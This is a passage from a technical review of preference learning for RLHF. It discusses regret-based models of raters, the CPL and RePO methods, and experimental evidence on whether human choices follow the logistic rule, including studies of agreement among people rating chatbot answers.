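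However, estimated advantages can be wrong in a way that comparisons don't reveal. In the task where each step has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Adding 1.5 to both makes them 1.5 and −0.5. Comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same, but the van now gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. If it were trained with these numbers as rewards, it would never finish, though it would still drive to the goal if it just took the action with the highest estimated advantage.

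Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the estimates in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those they could predict which approach would do better from two facts: whether the agent could gain by moving in a loop, and whether the best policy for the true reward finishes the task. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, brought the highest estimated advantage in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

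They apply the same idea to chatbots. Systems such as InstructGPT learn a score for each reply and then train the model to maximise it one reply at a time, even though a conversation may continue. Ignoring later turns needs a justification if the score is a reward, but not if it is an advantage, which already takes them into account. For example, a rater might score a clarifying question highly because it will lead to a better answer later. The training code is the same under either reading. This is a coherent account of why the training works, but the evidence that people judge by regret comes from people judging the behaviour of delivery vans rather than conversations.

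### Changing the score people use

An engineer could ask people to follow a preference model instead of finding one that fits them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests three ways of doing this, again using the delivery van and assigned rewards. In each experiment, one group was steered towards partial return, another towards regret, and a control group towards neither.

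- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or its regret, but nobody told subjects to use it.
- **Training.** Subjects learned to calculate one of the scores, practised with feedback, and then answered a question that named it. For partial return, this was "which path has the highest score so far?"
- **Changing the question.** The control group chose the path they preferred. The other groups chose the path with "better immediate outcomes" or the one that "reflects better decision-making".

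The researchers compared the log losses of the fitted models, as in the earlier study. They also measured how often people chose the clip with the better target score, as a percentage of all choices, because this check doesn't assume the logistic rule. The table gives these percentages, with the control group first.

| Intervention | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
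|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new setting | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In all four control groups, choices agreed with regret more often than with partial return. This is better evidence for regret than the difference in log loss, because it doesn't depend on a particular curve relating scores to probabilities. But people followed partial return much more closely when the experiment encouraged it. Displaying the numbers alone raised agreement with partial return by 27 percentage points.

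In the third row, subjects trained on the van and then judged clips of a spaceship on a map with different rewards. The partial-return training carried over, but the regret training had no effect. Regret is harder to calculate, and subjects who had learned it reported more trouble focusing than those who had learned partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and said they were less able to work out the score (4.6 against 6.0), but they agreed more with the rule they had learned (6.6 against 4.8). The regret group also had less room for improvement, because its control group already followed regret 73% of the time.

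A further experiment separated regret from a third score, the change in expected return. This is partial return plus the change in V* between the first and last states, so unlike regret it includes luck. The two scores are equivalent when each action has only one possible outcome, so the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the map. With ten people per group, asking which path people would "prefer to start with" raised agreement with the change in expected return only from 67.8% to 69.4%. Asking about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Measured by log loss, however, the first question significantly shifted choices towards regret, which the researchers had not intended.

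The groups in every experiment but the first were very small. The main statistical tests probably overstate how certain the results are, because they treat each comparison as a separate observation even though each person supplied about 50. The researchers also excluded many people for failing comprehension or attention checks, including 33 of 60 in the experiment on wording. The large effects of showing the numbers are more convincing than the small effects of wording.

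#### What follows if instructions can change the fit

These experiments kept the rewards fixed and changed how people used them. A finding that people judge by regret therefore partly reflects the question they were asked and what they saw on the screen. The criterion people use also affects what the noise scale means. Under a method that assumed partial return, the control group in the first experiment would look almost random, whereas the group that saw partial returns would look fairly reliable. An engineer who fitted s to each group might conclude that the second group was more careful, when it was actually answering by a different criterion.

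This is useful to engineers because rewriting an instruction is easier than inventing a new algorithm. But following the assumed model more closely doesn't guarantee a better learned reward. People trained in partial return followed it more closely than the control group, yet the rewards learned from their choices often led to poor driving. The likely cause was the problem with tasks that end at different times, since adding 50 simulated comparisons in which one clip reached the goal early improved the results. In the spaceship experiment, regret training didn't improve the fit, but the learned rewards produced near-optimal behaviour more often.

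Assigned rewards limit what the delivery task can show about real tasks. Its design separated what raters cared about from how they expressed it. In real tasks, people bring their own values and nobody can display the correct partial return, so telling a rater to consider only immediate outcomes might change what they care about as well as how they express it.

### What the rater expects to happen next

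Cho and colleagues object that CPL assumes optimal play after each action. This objection matters most when the agent is weak. A chess beginner, for example, might stumble on a brilliant move without understanding the plan behind it. The move scores well under CPL because a perfect player could exploit it, but it may score badly under Cho and colleagues' definition because the beginner will probably fail to follow it up.

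Their score for an action a in state x, taken by an agent with policy π, is

Q^π(x,a) − V*(x) = α [log π*(a|x) − D(x,a)].

Here Q^π is the expected reward, including CPL's entropy bonus, if the agent continues with its own policy π. D is the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences between π and the optimal policy π* in the states the agent visits later. If the agent is optimal, D is zero and only CPL's score remains.

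Calculating D exactly would require simulating the agent's future from every step. Cho and colleagues instead use the rest of the clip as a single sample of that future. When they don't know which policy produced a clip, they assume one that always takes the recorded actions. This worked nearly as well as knowing the policy when the clips came from similar policies, but much less well when the policies varied.

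They tested the method on the same six robot-arm tasks that Hejna's team used for CPL. The table shows success rates averaged across the tasks, calculated from the published results for datasets with one comparison per clip.

| Source of the clips | Imitating preferred clips | P-IQL | CPL | Policy-labelled learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that succeed about 50% of the time | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
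| A mixture with 20% and 50% success rates | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

The new method clearly beat CPL, and its lead grew when the clips came from a mixture of policies, as the theory predicts. Its advantage over P-IQL, which assumes partial return, was less consistent. On the mixed data, it won three tasks by wide margins and lost the other three. CPL did worse than imitating the preferred clips, although it had beaten P-IQL on most tasks in the paper that introduced it. Cho and colleagues note that their labels may be noisier than the originals. Both papers used simulated raters, so small differences in how those raters work may have changed which method did better.

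#### Extending regret to language models

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to step-by-step reasoning. They argue that someone who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares that with what the writer could have done instead. Readers may therefore prefer a promising start to a neater one that seems unlikely to reach a solution, but this preference may reverse if they expect the promising start to go wrong.

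Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), adds DPO's reference policy to the previous formula. For a reasoning step o after the text q, the score is

α [log(π*(o|q)/π_ref(o|q)) − D(q,o)],

where D now measures how far the model that wrote the solution will depart from the optimal policy in later steps. The first term is the log-ratio from DPO. To estimate the second, the method averages log(π/μ) over the remaining steps, where π is the policy in training and μ is the model that wrote the solution. Raising the probability of the later steps therefore raises the score of the earlier ones.

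Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 16,000 pairs of answers written by other Qwen models. On AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length, RePO won 55.1% of comparisons, KTO, whose loss function is based on prospect theory, won 52.3%, and DPO won 32.9%. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, KTO won 63.9%, RePO 60.1% and DPO 44.5%.

The mathematics training used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 61.2% of problems on the MATH benchmark. It solved 65.5% after RePO and 67.4% after KTO, but only 56.7% after DPO.

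Kim and colleagues ran an experiment to try to show that RePO already accounts for a human tendency to judge unfinished work harshly. They cut the endings off correct solutions and added training pairs in which the complete version was preferred. With 30,000 of these pairs, a smaller model trained with DPO improved from 72.6% to 77.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while RePO stayed at about 80%. However, an ordinary reward for correctness would also give a lower score to a solution without its answer, so the result can be explained without assuming that people imagine how a solution would continue. DPO also scored 77.3% without the extra pairs in the paper's main comparison. That is 4.7 points higher than its starting score in this experiment, a gap almost as large as the 5.1-point improvement.

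### Are better benchmark scores evidence about human judgement?

Kim and colleagues conclude that their results support regret as a faithful account of human feedback, but the scores are weak evidence for this. Their mathematics labels recorded only whether an answer was correct, their other training data were synthetic, and language models judged the general benchmarks. Since people didn't make these choices, a better model of human choice has no obvious advantage. RePO may have scored higher for other reasons, such as the extra weight it puts on the later steps of a good solution.

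KTO's results also suggest caution about using benchmark scores to infer how people judge. KTO starts from a different account of human psychology than RePO but performs about as well, so the scores would support both accounts about equally. Knox and colleagues give the theoretical reason for this caution, which is that a method with the wrong model of the rater can still find the right policy.

A direct test would show people the same clip with different information about who is in control, an expert or a beginner, and ask them to compare it with a second clip. If raters think about what the agent will actually do next, the information should change their choices. Partial return and CPL's version of regret both predict that it won't.

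## Do choices in laboratory and market data follow the logistic rule?

Choices between a single pair of options can't contradict the logistic rule, because some reward gap reproduces any split exactly unless everyone makes the same choice. The rule becomes testable when the same options appear in several comparisons, because one fixed reward per option and one noise scale must explain all of them. If they do, errors should become rarer as the reward gap grows, a third option should leave the odds between the first two unchanged, choices should be consistent across a chain of comparisons, and a person's noise should stay constant. Psychologists and economists have tested all four predictions.

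### Do people make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger?

People who judge which of two sounds is louder, or which of two lines is longer, make more mistakes and take longer when the two are close. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* reports that choices also become more consistent as preferences get stronger, in many tasks including choices between gambles and between payments at different dates.

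In preference data, nobody can directly measure the reward gap between two options, so it is easy to confirm the logistic rule by accident. If a researcher estimates each person's rewards from a set of choices and then plots the same choices against those rewards, an S-shaped curve can appear even if the people chose by tossing coins. This happens because the fit assigns large gaps to pairs in which one option happened to win often. A sound test estimates the rewards from some choices and checks the curve on others, or uses a gap known in advance.

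Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, analysed the choices of 155 people who saw 47 pairs of gambles four times each. Any two answers by the same person to the same pair agreed 80.7% of the time, about as often as if each person had an 89% chance of picking their favourite in every pair. Agreement was higher when the gambles' expected values, or average payouts, were further apart, as the rule predicts.

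*Noise in Cognition* distinguishes noise in people's estimates, which matters most when two options are close, from lapses, in which someone gives a response they didn't intend. Lapses can happen however far apart the options are, so they keep the error rate from falling to zero. Christiano's team allowed for lapses with its 10% correction.

Noise that depends on the gap can look like a change in preference. Suppose someone prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, and under expected utility theory it also divides the gap by four. If the gap was 2 at s = 1, the share of choices for the $3,000 option falls from 88% to 62%. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues discuss evidence that the shift seen in such paired choices, known as the common ratio effect, is compatible with this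 kind of noise. But symmetric noise can only weaken a majority, so it can't by itself explain the shift if most people switch to the $4,000 gamble.

### Are some options harder to compare than others?

The logistic rule treats all pairs with the same gap as equally difficult. Suppose a customer who uses 10 GB of data a month is choosing between phone plans.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per GB | Total cost |
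|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan | $10 | $5.00 | $60 |
| Plan A | $11 | $3.90 | $50 |
| Plan B | $30 | $2.00 | $50 |

Both new plans save the customer a net $10. Plan A's saving is easy to see because it costs $1 more in fees and saves $11 on data. Plan B costs $20 more in fees and saves $30 on data, so the customer has to do arithmetic to see the saving.

Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* that accuracy depends on the value gap divided by a measure of how different the options are. For phone plans, that measure is the total dollar size of the advantages and disadvantages. The ratio is 10/12, or 0.83, for Plan A and 10/50, or 0.2, for Plan B. It reaches its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good in every respect, which economists call dominance.

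Shubatt and Yang asked participants to choose plans for an imaginary customer. Participants earned more if the customer saved more, so every question had a correct answer. The researchers also ran an experiment on delayed payments and analysed existing data on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They measured how often people changed their answer when they saw the same pair again.

| Type of choice | Changed answers, easiest comparisons | Changed answers, hardest comparisons |
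|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | about 5% | more than 20% |
| Delayed payments | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gambles | 16% | nearly 30% |

Adjusting for the value gap didn't change these relationships. The phone plans provide the strongest evidence, because Shubatt and Yang knew the exact gap and didn't have to estimate it from choices. On the hard comparisons, people also made more outright errors, took longer and felt less sure.

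These differences are large enough to distort learned rewards. If people answer independently each time, someone who changes 5% of their answers picks the better plan 97% of the time, and someone who changes 20% picks it 89% of the time. An observer who assumes s = 1 would infer reward gaps of 3.6 and 2.1, even though the savings are the same in both cases. Shubatt and Yang likewise warn that choice rates may not reliably show how strong a preference is when noise varies between pairs.

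The way researchers ask about an option can also change its apparent rank. In another of Shubatt and Yang's experiments, 151 people considered gambles such as a 94% chance of $4.75 and a 21% chance of $21.25. When they chose directly, they mostly took the safer gamble, but when they gave each gamble a cash value, they put the riskier ones higher on average. The safer gambles ranked higher again when people expressed values as a chance of winning $24. Shubatt and Yang suggest that people who find an option hard to compare with a list of prices pick a value near the middle of the list. On this account, the underlying preferences are stable, but scores that people assign to options separately may not predict which option they choose.

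### What happens when people see a third option?

Debreu illustrated his objection about duplicates with recordings of Debussy and Beethoven, and the version with red and blue buses came later. In both examples, the duplicate takes too much share from the dissimilar option under the logistic rule. One would instead expect a new option to take most of its share from the options it resembles, a pattern psychologists call the similarity effect.

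In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden nevertheless used the rule to forecast demand for a new option, the BART rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area. He fitted logistic models to commuters' choices before BART opened and predicted that 6.3% of commuters would use it. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual figure was 6.2%. One accurate total is limited evidence, since errors about different groups of travellers can cancel out. Economists have also developed nested models, which group similar options, such as two buses, and drop the assumption that a new option takes the same proportion of users from every existing option.

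In the compromise effect, another context effect, people favour an option more when a new one makes it the middle choice. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky (1992) offered people a basic camera and a better, more expensive one, and half chose each. When they added an even more expensive model, 57% chose the middle camera and 22% the cheapest. The odds of choosing the middle camera over the cheapest rose from 1 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1.

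In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of two existing options, but not the other, makes the one it resembles more popular. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, offered people a safe gamble and a risky one, with or without a decoy slightly worse than the risky gamble. Some people saw the chances of winning as numbers and others as shaded areas on a wheel.

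| Gambles | Chances shown as | Chose the risky gamble, no decoy | Chose the risky gamble, with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger prizes | Numbers | 14% | 28% |
| Larger prizes | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Smaller prizes | Numbers | 21% | 37% |
| Smaller prizes | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

With numbers, the first decoy had roughly the same effect as raising the risky gamble's reward by 0.9 at s = 1, but it had almost no effect with wheels. Frederick and colleagues also ran 19 studies with more natural options, such as fruit, hotel rooms with photographs and drinks that people could taste, and found no attraction effect in any of them.

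The absence of an attraction effect doesn't prove that the odds stayed constant. In one study, adding a bottle labelled "Duck Fart Spring Water" reduced the share of a similar brand from 70% to 52%, though only 2% chose the new bottle. Constant odds would have left the brand with 69%. Across the 19 studies, the published shares imply that the target's share among people who didn't pick the decoy fell by an average of about 3 percentage points. This average is closer to the logistic rule's prediction of no change than to a large attraction effect, but the share rose in some studies and fell in others.

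Later work has found the attraction effect again under some conditions. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, found it throughout an experiment in which people chose between apartments. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) found the effect when the pictures showed differences in quantity, but the reverse effect when they showed differences in kind. Castillo replicated the effect with gambles that paid real money, but it was smaller than earlier studies had reported. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) point out that earlier experiments had shown it only when people were nearly indifferent between the original options, which is also when it costs them least.

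*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, helps to reconcile these results. Attraction, compromise and similarity effects all reliably changed the odds between existing options, which is enough to contradict the logistic rule. But the attraction and compromise effects only weakly increased the total share of the favoured option, the measure a shop manager would care about. There is less evidence from realistic experiments. Lang (2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects in *Context effects in consumer decision-making* and found that the most serious shortcoming was that many tests gave people's choices no economic consequences. The attraction and compromise effects had the best support from realistic experiments.

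### Are people's choices transitive?

Since people's choices vary, researchers test transitivity with percentages. Suppose people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the percentage for A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the first two percentages. The logistic rule is stricter still, because under it the first two percentages determine the third exactly.

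In 1969, Tversky designed five gambles to produce cyclic preferences. The prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. People saw the chances on a wheel, so the difference in chance between neighbouring gambles was hard to notice. Eight students compared each pair 20 times. Several preferred the gamble with the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the one with the better chance when comparing the first with the last.

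Tversky picked these eight participants from a group of 18 because their earlier choices suggested cycles, so the experiment doesn't show how common cycles are. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity for only one of the eight.

Even a real violation wouldn't prove that anyone held a cyclic preference. Suppose someone's mood varies equally between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each ranking is transitive, yet this person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two times out of three. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011) therefore tested whether a mixture of transitive rankings could explain people's choices. Any such mixture must satisfy

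P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober gave 18 new participants updated versions of Tversky's gambles, among others, and found that a mixture of transitive rankings fitted almost everyone's choices. Michael Birnbaum objected that such tests use only the percentage of times each option is chosen in a pair, and so can miss cycles. Someone who prefers A over B, B over C and C over A half the time, and follows the opposite cycle the other half, chooses each option 50% of the time in every pair and passes the test.

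The dispute leaves little evidence that cycles are common, but the logistic rule can fail without them. Suppose a traveller choosing between a week in Paris and a week in Rome picks each half the time. A travel agent then adds one free breakfast to the Paris trip. The traveller almost always prefers Paris with the breakfast to Paris without it, say 99% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires the traveller to choose Paris with breakfast over Rome at least 99% of the time, but one breakfast is unlikely to matter that much. 52% seems more plausible, and it would violate the strong condition without producing a cycle. Jörg Rieskamp, Jerome Busemeyer and Barbara Mellers reviewed the experimental literature in 2006 and concluded that people often violate the strong condition but rarely the weak one.

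### Does each person have one noise level?

Practice makes people's choices more consistent, but not necessarily better. In Spicer and colleagues' experiments, people's repeated answers agreed more as they went through the same gambles again. Their choices increasingly followed simple rules of thumb and did not move closer to expected value or expected utility. An observer would fit a smaller s to the later choices and might conclude that they revealed the person's values more clearly, when the person had only become more consistent in following a rule of thumb.

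Time pressure should also change s, according to a common model of how decisions unfold. In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until the balance reaches a threshold a in favour of one option. If the evidence drifts at an average rate v with variance σ² per unit of time, and the person starts out neutral, the chance of choosing the better option is

1 / (1 + exp(−2av/σ²)).

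If v is proportional to the reward gap, this is the logistic rule, with s inversely proportional to the threshold. People typically make more errors when they hurry, and the model can explain this with a lower threshold. Halving the threshold doubles s even though the person's preferences haven't changed, so s depends on the deadline as well as on the person.

If all the rewards double and s stays the same, every gap doubles and choices should become more reliable. *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards* tested people with blocks of high and low rewards, showing them each pair four times per block. They gave the same answer all four times in 75% of cases. Scaling up the rewards had no significant effect on consistency, although the reward difference between the options did. One explanation is that people judge a gap relative to the other rewards on offer, so s grows with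 the stakes. The result doesn't exclude a small effect of stakes.

Some of the variation in noise reflects lasting differences between people. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* found that people with better working memory and numeracy chose more consistently, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.25 in magnitude. These correlations are modest, so a test of ability would be a poor substitute for measuring each person's noise. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis, also links ability to errors but not to how much risk people want to take. Researchers who ignore these differences in noise could mistake them for differences in risk preference.

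### How much better can a flexible model predict choices?

Each experiment above tests one consequence of the rule. Large datasets can measure how much predictive accuracy a model loses overall by assuming it. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in any earlier dataset. They trained neural networks constrained to follow different theories and tested them on pairs left out of training.

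| Model | Pairs where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility: learned values for prizes | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory: learned values for prizes and weights for probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories, selected by looking at both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network that sees both gambles | 84.81% |

The first two models give each gamble a score and apply the logistic rule. They correctly predict the majority's choice in more than four pairs out of five, which is good for such a simple formula. The unconstrained network is about three percentage points more accurate. It also beats a network that could score each gamble in any way, as long as the score didn't depend on the other gamble. Peterson and colleagues conclude that the value people give a gamble depends on the gamble they compare it with, especially that gamble's prizes.

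For example, when one gamble dominated the other, meaning that its every outcome was better than every outcome of the other, the mixture model predicted choices well with a fixed error rate that didn't depend on the gambles' values. Under the logistic rule, errors would instead become rarer as the difference in value grew.

Shubatt and Yang's model gives each gamble a fixed value and varies only the noise, according to how hard the two gambles are to compare. On a dataset that includes Peterson and colleagues' choices, it explained 72% of the variation in choice rates, compared with 59% for a leading version of prospect theory with logistic errors. Some of what looks like changing values may therefore be changing noise. This matters for preference learning because there is no fixed reward to learn if the values change, but there may be one if only the noise changes, although a model with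 a constant s would measure it badly.

Departures from simple theories are hard to see in small samples. In Peterson and colleagues' data, theories written by researchers tended to beat machine learning when both had only as much data as in earlier experiments, but machine learning tended to win when both had more. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) notes that fairly generic machine-learning models had already beaten psychological theories in a prediction contest with 210 pairs of gambles.

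Newer models cover many more kinds of behaviour. Centaur, one of the projects in the NOMIS Foundation's *The Computer Science of Human Decisions*, is a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) pursues similar aims with smaller models. Language models turn scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann rule, but their success is not evidence that people follow that rule. This is because a network can change an option's score whenever anything else in the prompt changes, which allows the formula to reproduce any pattern of choices.

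### Does the logistic rule explain behaviour in games?

The rule's main success in economics has come from games, where a player's best choice depends on what others do. In quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, each player chooses noisily, usually by the logistic rule, with expected payoffs calculated from the other players' choice probabilities. In equilibrium, the probabilities used to calculate these payoffs match the probabilities with which the players choose. As s approaches zero, the quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

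The game below shows the effect of the noise. Each cell lists the row player's payoff in cents, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the row player picks Top half the time, because any other mix would give the column player a clear best reply. That probability doesn't depend on the 320 payoff, so changing the payoff shouldn't affect how often row players choose Top. But when Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001) had people play this game once, 96% of row players chose Top. When they replaced 320 with 44, only 8% did.

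Players who follow the logistic rule respond to the size of their own payoff. With s = 20 cents, solving the two choice equations together gives probabilities of 82% for Top and 22% for Left, while 16% of Goeree and Holt's column players chose Left. These predictions are much closer to the observed choices than those of Nash equilibrium. The rule predicts the direction of the effect but underestimates its size, since no single value of s raises the probability of Top above about 85%.

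Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok (2008) showed that the general form of the theory, which doesn't require logistic noise, can fit any behaviour in any such game. Suppose A is better than B by 1, yet 90% of players choose B. The theory can fit this if players overestimate B's value by 1.5 nine times in ten and underestimate it by 13.5 otherwise. These errors average zero, and B looks better 90% of the time. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the theory unless something limits the errors, such as the logistic form or using the same s in several games.

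That second restriction looks doubtful. Another project on the NOMIS Foundation's page studied more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games. A neural network predicted the decisions better than the leading theories did, and the researchers found that people's ability to respond well depended on the game's complexity. Complexity seems to change the noise in people's choices in games much as difficult trade-offs change it in choices between phone plans.

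### Which violations matter when people compare only two options?

DPO and CPL learn from pairs, so the attraction and compromise effects cannot arise within a single comparison. These effects could still enter the data if raters see more than two options at once. For example, the pairs used to train InstructGPT came from rankings of several answers. A poor answer in the set could have made a similar but better one look more attractive, and this influence would not be visible in the pairs.

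Earlier comparisons can also influence later ones. Lang's review includes the background contrast effect, in which the trade-off between price and quality in one set of products affects people's choices from the next set. Spicer and colleagues looked for one consequence of this kind of influence by repeating gambles in the same order or a different one. The order made no difference to how consistently people chose, which suggests that recent pairs had little influence in that task. Other effects in Lang's review need only two options, such as those that occur when researchers draw attention to features the products share.

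Differences in comparability are harder to avoid because they arise within each pair. To see how they affect a fitted reward, suppose an engineer uses the logistic rule to fit one reward per trip to the traveller's choices, with each pair of trips compared equally often.

| Comparison | Traveller's choices for the first trip | Best logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris with breakfast against Paris | 99% | 82% |
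| Paris with breakfast against Rome | 52% | 69% |
| Rome against Paris | 50% | 67% |

The fit gets all three percentages wrong by 17 points. Because the free breakfast is chosen almost every time, the fitted rewards for the two Paris trips have to be far apart, with Rome between them. The engineer would conclude that the traveller clearly prefers Rome to Paris, and that adding a free breakfast to the Paris trip reverses that preference. Collecting more of the same comparisons wouldn't correct either conclusion. The error would shrink with fewer comparisons between the two Paris trips, so the fitted rewards depend on which pairs the engineer chose to show as well as on what the traveller wants.

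## Do people who rate language-model answers follow the rule?

Most preference data for language models can't be used to test the logistic rule, because a typical answer appears in only one comparison, judged by one person. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts such data with sports leagues and chatbot leaderboards, where the same few competitors meet repeatedly. The useful evidence comes from datasets in which several people judged the same pair, or one person judged it twice.

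### What the agreement figures measure

The agreement rates of 60% to 75% that papers often give for raters measure different things. InstructGPT's 72.6% is agreement between labellers, while the 60% from Ziegler's team is for choosing the best of four texts. The 63% figure is for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes it as the rate at which researchers agreed with annotators, but *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) cites the HH-RLHF paper for "intra-annotator disagreement", which would mean that individuals contradicted themselves.

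Another popular figure, that raters diverge on more than 30% of pairs, comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024). In *Diverging Preferences*, they studied two datasets that keep every rater's label. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them reported ties or only slight preferences. In MultiPref, four people judged each of 10,000 pairs, and they diverged on 39%. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the answers in each of 12,000 pairs, and their scores diverged on 24%.

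The more people judge a pair of answers, the more likely it is that at least one of them dissents. If four people each have an 88% chance of choosing the better answer, at least one will dissent on 40% of pairs, although any two of them will agree on 79%. MultiPref's 39% disagreement rate is therefore not obviously worse than InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate.

Ties make the figures even harder to compare. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time but opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. In the other cases, one person saw a tie and the other didn't. *TaP* (2025) also allowed ties but found agreement close to 80% on 300 pairs of chatbot answers. The logistic rule assigns no probability to a tie, so engineers have to drop ties, split them or forbid them.

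In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) did not allow ties. Three to five raters per pair had to call one answer slightly better, better or much better, unless both were too bad to compare. Agreement in the raw labels was 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair, and dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart and the 22% where they averaged roughly zero. Selecting labels that agreed necessarily raised agreement, which reached 0.878. An engineer who fitted the noise scale s to the filtered data would greatly overestimate the raters' reliability.

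### Would the same person choose again?

Asking people the same question twice can separate random changes of mind from lasting differences between them, both of which the logistic rule treats as noise. If each rater has a personal probability p of choosing A, then on average

repeat agreement − agreement between raters = 2 × variance of p across raters.

The difference is zero if all disagreement is noise.

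None of the datasets above gives both rates for the same pairs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that public data usually contain only the prompt, the two answers and a label. Rater identities are often missing, and records of what a rater had just seen, or how tired they were, are rarer still. Identities alone would help, since Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that anonymous pairwise choices can't reveal what types of rater a population contains. Without identities, learning this requires rankings of at least three answers.

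*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people make the same choice twice. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, and one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days.

| First judgement | Pairs | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
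| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

Stronger preferences were more stable, as the rule predicts, though with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. Some of the changes may also have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Putting this 68.0% into the formula with InstructGPT's 72.6% would give a negative variance, which is impossible. The two rates come from different tasks, so combining them can't replace a study that measures both.

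People also score the same answer inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset of chatbot answers scored from 0 to 100, for near-identical items that the same person had scored more than once. In 136 of 683 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The paper's mean difference of 23.7 points is hard to reconcile with this count, because it would require those 136 cases to differ by nearly 60 points on average. Inconsistent scores also don't imply inconsistent choices, because if someone scores everything more generously on some days, the shift cancels when they compare two answers.

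The same researchers looked at PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When people rated two wordings of the same request, their ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. The less consistent half of raters also judged prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri's team conclude that inconsistent ratings lean in one direction, which symmetric noise can't represent. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be an artefact, since anyone who rates almost everything close to 100 will look consistent.

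Asking people to explain their choices is a poor check on whether they meant them, so the written reasons that HelpSteer2-Preference collects are weak evidence that a label is stable. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then, on some trials, showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. In 91% of 200 such trials, they didn't object. This shows that people will often justify a choice they never made, but not that they would choose differently a second time.

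Zhang's team argue that most disagreement reflects differences in taste rather than error. They read samples of pairs of answers that raters disagreed on and assigned one or more causes to each pair.

| Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
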